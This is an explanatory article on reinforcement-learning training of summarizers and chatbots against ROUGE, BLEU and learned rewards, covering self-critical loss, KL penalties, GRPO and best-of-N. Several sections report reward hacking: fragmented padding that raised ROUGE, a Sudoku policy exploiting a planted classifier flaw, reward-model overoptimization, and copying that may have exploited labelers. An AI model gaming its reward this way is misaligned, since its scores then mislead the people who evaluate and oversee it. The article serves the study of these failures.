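# Training summarization and dialogue models on ROUGE, embedding and factual-consistency rewards

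## How is a summarizer or chatbot trained to raise an automatic score?

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. A dialogue model, or chatbot, reads the conversation so far, sometimes together with a background document, and writes the next reply. Both tasks allow many acceptable outputs, so researchers grade them with automatic scores rather than by exact match with an answer key. These scores are formulas or small models that turn a text into a number. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained models on those scores. The model writes a text, a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring texts less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward and the model being trained is the policy.

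### Summaries and the datasets behind them

An extractive summarizer copies sentences or phrases from the source. An abstractive one writes new sentences, which read more naturally but can get the facts wrong. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that up to 30% of the summaries from abstractive models of that time distorted or invented facts. In its example, a news report describes a magnitude-4.8 earthquake with no known injuries, but the summary says a powerful earthquake killed at least seven people. That summary is unfaithful, meaning that it makes claims the source doesn't support. A claim is factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. A summary that adds a correct date missing from the article is therefore factual on that point but not faithful.

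Most of the experiments use one of a few datasets. One of them, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with multi-sentence summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) prepared a version with 287,113 training examples for *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Its articles average 632 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and its summaries average 53. The summaries stay close to the wording of the articles.

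XSum requires more rewriting than CNN and Daily Mail. About 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, against about 54% for the other two. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opened with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author, which they removed from the article and used as the summary.

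The drawback of building a dataset this way is that an introduction often contains facts that the journalist did not repeat further down. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators check each of 500 XSum references, the human-written summaries that serve as examples. In 76.9% of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Much of the extra material is presumably true. For instance, one reference gives 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, but the article never mentions the year. Still, training a model to imitate such references teaches it to add details that are not in the article.

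The third recurring dataset, Reddit TL;DR, pairs Reddit posts with the short summaries their posters added under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The writers are amateurs and their language is informal.

### ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of scores that count what a generated summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each version, precision is the number of matches divided by the number of words (or word pairs) in the generated summary. Recall is the same number of matches divided by the number in the reference. Researchers usually report F1, which combines the two:

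F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "police arrested two men in Leeds". The table gives F1 scores for a scramble of those words, a good paraphrase and a fragment.

| Generated summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds men two in police arrested | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| officers detained a pair of suspects in Leeds | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
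| in Leeds | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The scramble has all six words of the reference and no others, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect. Its longest in-order match is two words ("police arrested", for example), so its ROUGE-L is 2/6, or 0.33. The paraphrase shares only "in" and "Leeds" with the reference, so its precision is 2/8, its recall is 2/6, and its F1 is 0.29 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The paraphrase is the only one of the three that a newspaper could print, but it scores lowest in every column.

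Word overlap can also miss a reversal of meaning. Huang and colleagues give two sentences about a holiday in Hawaii that differ only in the word "not". All six words of the shorter sentence appear in the seven-word one, so ROUGE-1 is 0.92.

Copying from the article scores well when the reference summaries stay close to it. When Narayan and colleagues scored each article's opening sentences as its summary, ROUGE-1 was 40.7 out of 100 for Daily Mail and 16.3 for XSum.

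### Scores with and without a reference

ROUGE compares the output with a human-written reference and ignores the source, so the quality of the reference limits the quality of the score. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), a study of more factual summarizers, points out that when an XSum reference contains a detail the source doesn't support, a model that leaves the detail out scores lower than a model that invents the same one.

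Several other scores recur as rewards:

- Embedding similarity, of which BERTScore is the best-known version, matches words by the closeness of their context-dependent vectors, so that "officers" can earn partial credit for "police".
- An entailment score comes from a classifier that estimates whether the summary follows from the source.
- A question-answering score comes from a program that writes questions about the summary, answers them from the source, and checks whether the answers agree.
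- A learned preference score comes from a reward model, which is a network that researchers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs.

Entailment scores and most question-answering scores of this kind are reference-free. They need only the source and the output, so a bad reference cannot distort them. But they also lack the information a reference gives about what a summary should mention. Maynez and colleagues noted that the first sentence of any article follows from the article, even if it is a poor summary, and advised pairing entailment with a reference-based score.

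### Why these scores need reinforcement learning

A supervised model learns to imitate reference summaries. At each position, it receives the article and the reference summary up to that point and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that comes next in the reference. This probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so we can use calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each parameter.

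Paulus and colleagues name two weaknesses of imitation. The first, called exposure bias, is that the model always continues from a correct beginning during training but has to continue from its own words in use, so its errors accumulate. The second is that imitation treats a single reference as the right answer, even though many other wordings and sentence orders would be acceptable.

Training on ROUGE would address both problems, but ROUGE has no useful gradient because it is computed from finished words. A tiny change in a model parameter usually leaves every chosen word, and therefore the score, unchanged, while a slightly larger change swaps one word for another and makes the score jump. A neural scorer that takes finished text as input has the same problem.

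The way round it is to work with the average score over all the texts the policy might write, each weighted by its probability. That average does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. Its gradient is

∇ E[r(y)] = E[r(y) × ∇ log p(y)]

where y is a text sampled from the policy, p(y) is its probability, r(y) is its reward and E stands for the average over samples. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate it. An algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE puts the formula to work: sample a text, score it, and raise the log-probability of its words in proportion to the score.

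### The self-critical loss

Plain REINFORCE gives noisy gradient estimates. ROUGE is never negative, so each update pushes up the probability of every sampled text, and only the size of the push differs. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from each text's reward, so that the probability of below-average texts is pushed down. This does not bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all texts add up to one, which makes the baseline's contribution average out to zero.

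Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, took the baseline from the policy itself. Paulus and colleagues then applied the method to summaries. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a summary by sampling, drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. The policy writes a second, "greedy" summary by taking the most probable word every time.
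3. A program computes the ROUGE score of each against the reference.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss L = (r(greedy) − r(sample)) × log p(sample).

If the sample scores higher than the greedy text, the bracket is negative, so lowering L makes the sample more probable; if it scores lower, lowering L makes it less probable.

In the Leeds example, suppose the greedy text is "police arrested men", which scores 0.67 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. If the policy samples the good paraphrase, the difference is −0.38 and training suppresses it. If the policy samples the scramble and the reward is ROUGE-1, the difference is +0.33 and training promotes it. With ROUGE-L as the reward, training suppresses the scramble too. The choice of score therefore determines which faults the policy can learn. Every word in a sampled text also gets the same weight. Rennie and colleagues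 tried variants that weight each word by the reward still to come after it, but found no significant further gain.

Rennie and colleagues applied the method to image captioning and raised the best published result on CIDEr, another overlap score, from 104.9 to 114.7. By the time Luo published *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020), the method had quickly become a popular way to optimize evaluation metrics, including ROUGE. Luo got better results without extra computation by using a different baseline. Paulus and colleagues had already warned that a model can raise its ROUGE score without its output becoming more readable or relevant. They tested a mixed loss, γ × (self-critical loss) + (1 − γ) × (imitation loss), hoping the imitation part would keep the language natural.

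### The KL penalty

A more common way to hold a policy back is to charge it for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the supervised model. The training reward becomes

r(y) − β × [log p(y) − log p₀(y)]

where p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same text and β sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own texts, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the policy has made some text 100 times more probable than it was at the start, the bracket is 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). At β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.46, more than the difference between any two of the ROUGE-L scores in the table. Odd texts that the supervised model would almost never write have to earn a great deal of reward to pay for themselves.

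The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and a policy can get worse without moving far. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, found β hard to set well, and in some of their experiments even a large β did not eliminate the undesirable outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that at a given distance from the starting model, true quality was no better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

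### GRPO

For some years the standard algorithm for training language models on reward models was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that report), a scorer rates them all, and each answer's "advantage" is

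(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of every word in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A limit is set on how much a single update can change these probabilities.

For example, a group of four summaries might contain "police arrested two men", "police arrested men", the scramble and the paraphrase, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.80, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.29. Subtracting the mean (0.52) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.22) gives advantages of about +1.3, +0.7, −0.9 and −1.1. The paraphrase has the lowest advantage, so training pushes its probability down the most.

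Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small errors in an imperfect scorer. Two answers with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, a minor quirk of the scorer can determine the direction of the update.

DeepSeek later used GRPO outside mathematics, in the general post-training of its chatbot model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). DeepSeekMath subtracts the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, in the loss rather than the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this placement as standard for GRPO. Some recent work drops the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so for mathematical reasoning, where the reward comes from a rule-based check of the answer. Such a check is probably harder to exploit than a count of shared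 words.

### Best-of-N selection

It is possible to optimize a score without training anything. In best-of-N selection the model writes N texts for the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the top one. The parameters stay as they were, but the texts that reach the user come from a different distribution, and its KL divergence from the original has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

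The KL distance between best-of-N sampling and the original model is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. It grows slowly because every candidate is still something the original model would write. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the result of the last one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes a much larger KL distance than best-of-N to improve quality, and also to degrade it.

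Maynez and colleagues used an entailment score to choose among the summaries that four systems had written for each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because three of the four systems had clearly lower ROUGE to begin with.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if a score agrees fairly well with human judgement on ordinary summaries, some summaries will score higher than they deserve. In an ordinary batch, these are few and do little harm. But selecting texts for a high score, whether by training or by best-of-N, favors overrated texts along with good ones, and stronger selection brings in more of the overrated ones. The score may then no longer agree with human judgement on the selected texts.

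These scores agreed modestly with human judgements from the start. Maynez and colleagues compared several of them with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness on XSum, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.43 for entailment, 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore.

Tests on ordinary examples can completely miss a flaw in a reward model that training then exploits, as Pang and colleagues showed with Sudoku grids. They trained a classifier to recognize valid grids, using a million examples that included 500 invalid grids labeled "valid". Those 500 were the only examples that ended in the digit 7. On ordinary test grids the classifier was right 99.3% of the time. They then trained a policy to complete grids, with the classifier's output as the reward. The average reward rose above 0.8, but around 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than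 15% were ever valid. A model trained to imitate the examples labeled "valid", including the mislabeled ones, got 74.7% right. Pang and colleagues planted the flaw on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how common such flaws are.

Gao and colleagues measured the same effect on general instructions to language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. When they optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, the score follows d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient). The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to texts unlike any in the smaller model's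 training data. They give the example of a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and keeps giving them higher scores past the point where length helps.

Training a reward model on more human comparisons makes it harder to exploit, but the returns diminish fast. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which had up to 300,000 comparisons and again used a large reward model in place of people. A policy's KL divergence can therefore safely reach only about log M, and doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons. More comparisons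 don't improve ROUGE, because it is a fixed formula that isn't trained on data.

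## What happened when summarizers were trained on ROUGE?

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail. The first only imitated the reference summaries. The other two started from that supervised model and continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. One of them used only the self-critical loss, and the other combined it with the imitation loss.

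Crowd workers then rated the summaries of 100 test articles, with five workers for each summary. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts). They saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
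|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Only ROUGE-L was the reward, but all three ROUGE scores rose, so checking a second overlap score would not have revealed the poor readability. ROUGE-1 also rose on New York Times articles, from 44.26 to 47.22, but the raters saw only CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

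### The Jenson Button summary

One of the test articles reports that the racing driver Jenson Button missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a fault in his car. The imitation-only model's summary scored 41.58 on ROUGE-1, and the pure reinforcement learning model's summary scored 50.00.

The higher-scoring summary opens with two good sentences, copied almost word for word from the article. It then has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, but in the article Lewis Hamilton did. The rest is incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with the single words "In" and "And" among stray full stops.

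This model's most common readability fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end of its summaries. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

### Why fragments pay

Paulus and colleagues did not explain why the policy learned to write fragments, but the formula for F1 suggests a reason. Suppose a summary of n words has m matches with a reference of r words. Precision is m/n and recall is m/r, so F1 simplifies to

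F1 = 2m / (n + r)

One more word raises n by 1, and it raises m by 1 if it matches. If it matches with probability p, the expected F1 becomes 2(m + p) / (n + r + 1). This is higher than before whenever

p > m / (n + r) = F1/2

Adding a word to a summary raises its expected F1 if the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1. For example, a 50-word summary that shares 20 words with a 50-word reference has an F1 of 40/100, or 0.40, so the threshold is 0.20. If we add ten words and three of them match, F1 rises to 46/110, or 0.42, while precision falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

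Nothing in the formula requires the extra words to form a sentence. Common words like "in" and "and" are good bets because most references contain them, and so are names from the article. We can check this on the Button summary by counting words. Its first four sentences have 39 words, of which 25 match the 61-word reference, so F1 is 0.50. The broken tail adds 14 words. Five of them match ("Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "races" and "and"), and F1 rises to 0.53. The match rate in the tail is 36%, well above the threshold of 25%. (The published score of 50.00 is slightly lower, probably because Paulus and colleagues scored a version with placeholders for names and numbers.)

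When a summary has several sentences, the standard ROUGE program computes ROUGE-L by finding ordered matches sentence by sentence and pooling them. One-word sentences therefore avoid the word-order requirement, which should otherwise discourage disconnected words. If the training reward was computed this way, the extra full stops may have been part of the exploit.

The formula also fits what happened with ROUGE-2. Pairs of words match less often than single words, so ROUGE-2 scores are lower, and so is the threshold. At a ROUGE-2 of 0.16, about the average for these models, adding a word raises the expected score if the pair it completes has more than an 8% chance of matching. That threshold is so low that writing more is nearly always worthwhile.

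Overlap scores still reward excess length in current models. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used SARI, which compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. Before any reinforcement learning, they noticed that their 7-billion-parameter model often failed to stop, and that its overlong outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short. The extra text lowered the deletion part of SARI but gave the model more chances to match the reference.

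They therefore added a length penalty to their GRPO reward. If an output exceeds the reference by more than five words, the penalty multiplies the reward by exp(−4 × excess words / reference words). With a 20-word reference, a 30-word output keeps 14% of its reward. They also deducted 0.5 for copying the source sentence unchanged, unless the reference did the same. During training, the share of outputs that triggered the length penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

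Length can account for a large part of a ROUGE gain. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on XSum. The model scored 0.26 on ROUGE-1 with imitation learning and 0.39 with reinforcement learning. The reward was a learned score plus a penalty for every token beyond the reference length, so the model was not trained on ROUGE directly. But the imitation model's outputs scored 0.40 when Solway cut them at the first line break.

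### Mixing in imitation

Paulus and colleagues used a mixed loss to address the fragments. They set γ, the weight of the reinforcement learning part, to 0.9984, which left a weight of 0.0016 for imitation. Imitation can still influence the policy at this weight because the two parts have different scales. The self-critical loss is multiplied by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small, while the imitation loss has no such factor. Imitation can therefore keep pulling the policy back towards the references, which hardly ever contain a sentence like "In."

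The mixed loss kept a little over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 (1.57 of 2.86 points), and readability recovered completely. The mixed-loss model was rated about 0.3 points higher than the imitation-only model on both scales, but Paulus and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, so it may not reflect a real improvement.

The raters were not asked whether the summaries were true. The mixed-loss summary of the Button article has no fragments, but it describes Button as someone's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the 11 races are those since Hamilton and Rosberg collided in Belgium, and neither driver was Button's team mate.

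### What repetition blocking hid

Paulus and colleagues also prevented all these summaries from repeating a three-word sequence, because reference summaries almost never do. At test time, the program set a word's probability to zero whenever it would complete a sequence already in the summary.

This is a sensible way to improve a summarizer, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret. Because the ban did not apply during training, a policy could have learned to repeat itself, and neither the ROUGE scores nor the human ratings would have shown it. The ban may also have caused some of the fragments, because a policy whose most likely next word is blocked has to continue with a less likely one. Paulus and colleagues published no results without the ban, so we can't tell how much repetition it removed or whether reinforcement learning had made repetition more common.

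### Reinforcement learning for choosing sentences only

Another way to prevent fragments is to use the reward only to train sentence selection. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) uses two networks. An extractor picks sentences from the article, and a rewriter shortens and paraphrases each one. Both first learn by imitation. Reinforcement learning then trains only the extractor, while the rewriter stays fixed.

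Each time the extractor picks a sentence, the rewriter rewrites it, and the reward is the ROUGE-L F1 between the rewritten sentence and the corresponding reference sentence. The extractor can also choose to stop, and the reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 F1 of the whole summary. Surplus sentences get no reward, so there is much less incentive to pad the summary.

Reinforcement learning increased ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04. A final step that chose the least repetitive combination of rewrites raised it to 40.88. On the version of the dataset that Paulus and colleagues used, the full system scored 39.66, close to the 39.87 they got with a mixed loss.

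Human raters compared Chen and Bansal's full system with an earlier supervised summarizer on 100 articles, with three raters per article. They preferred the full system's summaries for relevance by 137 votes to 120, with 43 ties, and for readability by 133 to 128, with 39 ties. Margins this small could easily be due to chance. The raters also didn't see summaries from word-level reinforcement learning, or from Chen and Bansal's system before reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that training the extractor on ROUGE avoided the collapse in readability that Paulus and colleagues had seen.

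Choosing sentences by ROUGE does not always improve other scores. When Chen and Bansal used the extractor without the rewriter, reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 from 40.17 to 41.47, but METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, fell from 22.81 to 22.35. With the rewriter, METEOR rose from 19.39 to 21.00. In preliminary experiments, they also trained the rewriter by reinforcement learning, but this did not improve ROUGE, most likely because rewarding each sentence separately allows the sentences to repeat one another.

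*LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) restricted the policy further. The system summarizes European Union laws by selecting whole paragraphs until it reaches the length of the reference summary, so the policy can't write fragments or benefit from extra length. This left little room for gains. On English laws, training with a reward that averaged three ROUGE scores raised ROUGE-1 from 54.81 to 54.96 and ROUGE-L from 36.04 to 36.57, while ROUGE-2 fell from 24.64 to 24.57.

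### Pretrained summarizers

Early summarizers learned to write mostly from summarization data. By 2020, researchers usually started from a model pretrained on large amounts of general text. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) tested ROUGE-L rewards on one such model, Google's PEGASUS. They trained it by imitation on each of nine datasets and then continued with a mixed loss.

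On CNN/Daily Mail, Parnell and colleagues' best variants raised ROUGE-1 from 40.58 to 40.88, about a tenth of the gain Paulus and colleagues got from pure reinforcement learning, and ROUGE-2 fell slightly. The gains were larger on some other datasets, including 1.4 points on XSum and 1.8 on a set of email subject lines. Parnell and colleagues concluded that a ROUGE reward "does not easily translate into improved performance". They collected no human ratings, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed any difference.

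Parnell and colleagues tried several weightings of the two losses in runs on the full training data. ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail was 35.56 with 90% of the weight on imitation, 24.36 with 50%, and 3.50 with 10%. Training was unstable and the reward itself collapsed, whereas in the Button summary the policy had found a way to raise its reward. In much shorter runs on 1,000 examples, the 10% setting still scored 40.30. The researchers also updated the model on one example at a time because of limited computing resources, which may have made the instability worse.

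### Overlap rewards for large language models

In 2025, two experiments with GRPO reached nearly opposite conclusions about overlap rewards for large language models. Both trained models to follow general instructions rather than to summarize.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of the output's one- to four-word sequences occur in a reference, and it penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. It rewards padding less than F1 does. Once the output is as long as the reference, an extra word raises single-word precision only if its chance of matching exceeds the current precision, which is twice the threshold for F1. Disconnected words also rarely complete a matching four-word sequence.

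They started from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained on the 5,000 of 50,000 prompts where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, with another language model as the judge. The imitation models trained for the same number of steps as the others.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | Learned reward model | BLEU reward |
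|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU clearly improved all three models, and for two of them it nearly matched or slightly beat training on a reward model. But supervised training on the same references did better than BLEU for both Qwen models and about equally well for Llama. BLEU can therefore replace a reward model and needs fewer resources, but these results give little reason to prefer it to ordinary supervised training.

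Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Both raters were co-authors, though they did not know which model had written which answer. After training on BLEU, the model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU is very unlikely to have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

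In the other experiment, training on ROUGE lowered the models' scores. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE-L as the reward for versions of Qwen2.5 that already followed instructions well. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two learned rewards raised the larger model's average to about 4.0.

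The quality of the references probably explains much of the disagreement. An overlap reward trains the policy to write more like the references, which helps only if they are better than what the policy already writes. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no training in following instructions, so almost any competent reference was an improvement. Li and colleagues used references that included Reddit answers and the outputs of an older OpenAI model. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate these references directly, its grade fell to 2.59, lower than with ROUGE.

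Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed only the references. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, training with their original references raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 45.3. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, left it at 34.6, almost where it had started. Gemini's answers were very long, and in a separate test BLEU agreed less well with human preferences when the reference and the answers differed greatly in length. So a strong starting model already writes fluently, but improving it requires better references that resemble the answers people want in length as well as content.

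Summarizers can also be trained without references. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) describes a form of GRPO that rewards agreement among the model's own samples. On XSum, it raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L from 0.361 to 0.419, but a Mistral model's only from 0.230 to 0.243. In the same experiments, some reference-based training over-optimized its reward metric and did not improve ROUGE-L.

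## Did people prefer summaries trained on human judgements to summaries trained on ROUGE?

In the few experiments that compared them directly, people preferred summaries trained or selected with a learned reward, a network that predicts people's ratings or choices, to those that used ROUGE. But these experiments either used few articles or selected among finished summaries without training a policy. The best-known study, from OpenAI in 2020, mainly compared human feedback with imitation of reference summaries. Learned rewards also had their own flaws that models could exploit.

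### Predicting ratings of single summaries

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues began by checking ROUGE against existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries. For each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, these were the reference summary and the outputs of four systems, including two of Paulus and colleagues' models. Five crowd workers had rated each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1.

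The rank correlation with the average rating was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE-L met that definition.

ROUGE is better at ranking whole systems than individual summaries, because errors in individual scores partly cancel when researchers average over many articles. Reinforcement learning, however, rewards or penalizes each summary by its own score. Random errors may still cancel over many updates, but systematic errors, such as credit for extra words, push the policy in the same direction each time.

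Böhm and colleagues then trained a network to score a summary from the article alone, without a reference. They trained it on pairs of summaries of the same article. If the network gives them scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A summary that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns the highest possible probability to people's actual preferences. On summaries left out of training, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, and 56% of the summaries the network classed as good were actually good.

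### One summarizer, two rewards

The cleanest comparison used Chen and Bansal's system, which uses reinforcement learning only to train the selection of sentences, while a fixed network rewrites the selected sentences. Böhm and colleagues trained the system once with its original ROUGE reward and once with their learned reward. Three people rated the summaries that both versions produced for 20 articles.

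| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average human rating | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

The difference in ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0057), even with so few articles. One reason for the difference was repetition, as six summaries from the ROUGE version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned version. Some of the reduction in repetition may have come from how sentences were rewarded. The ROUGE version scored each sentence separately against a reference sentence, while the learned version rewarded each new sentence for how much it improved the whole summary, so there was less to gain from repeating a point.

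Neither reward could correct the rewriter's mistakes. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

Five people also rated three systems that only extract sentences, on 30 articles. Their ranking was the exact reverse of the ROUGE ranking.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) | Average length in tokens |
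|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Bansal's, without the rewriter | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| NeuralTD | Learned | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |

This result is weaker evidence about the choice of reward, because the systems differ in other ways. NeuralTD trains a new policy for every article and gets a bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences. The two ROUGE-trained systems also differ by 0.61 points, more than the 0.25 between Refresh and NeuralTD. Böhm and colleagues attribute the first system's high ROUGE to its longer summaries. Four of those 30 summaries repeated material and averaged 1.2, but the rest still averaged about 1.7. The experiment does show that a lead of one or two ROUGE points isn't enough to predict which system people will prefer.

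### A policy that copied whole sentences

Human judgements can be a poor target too. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries. They trained a reward model on 60,000 such choices and used it, with a KL penalty, to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers kept judging new summaries during training so that the reward model would stay accurate as the policy changed.

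Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references in 96% of cases on Reddit TL;DR and 84% on CNN/Daily Mail. Ziegler and colleagues found these numbers worrying because the model had mostly learned to copy, using whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. It copied selectively, nearly always skipping greetings and similar openings, but GPT-2 did the same before this training. Labelers still slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences, choosing the trained model over it 45% of the time on TL;DR and 40% on CNN/Daily Mail.

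Copying has an advantage because a copied sentence is usually true to the source. When the researchers themselves checked 30 of the copying model's summaries per dataset, 26 on TL;DR and 29 on CNN/Daily Mail were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a supervised model. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying.

The other explanation is that labelers mostly checked whether sentences appeared in the source, which is much quicker than judging a paraphrase. On TL;DR, labelers chose the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The same labeling service also supplied the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the labelers' habits would have scored well there too.

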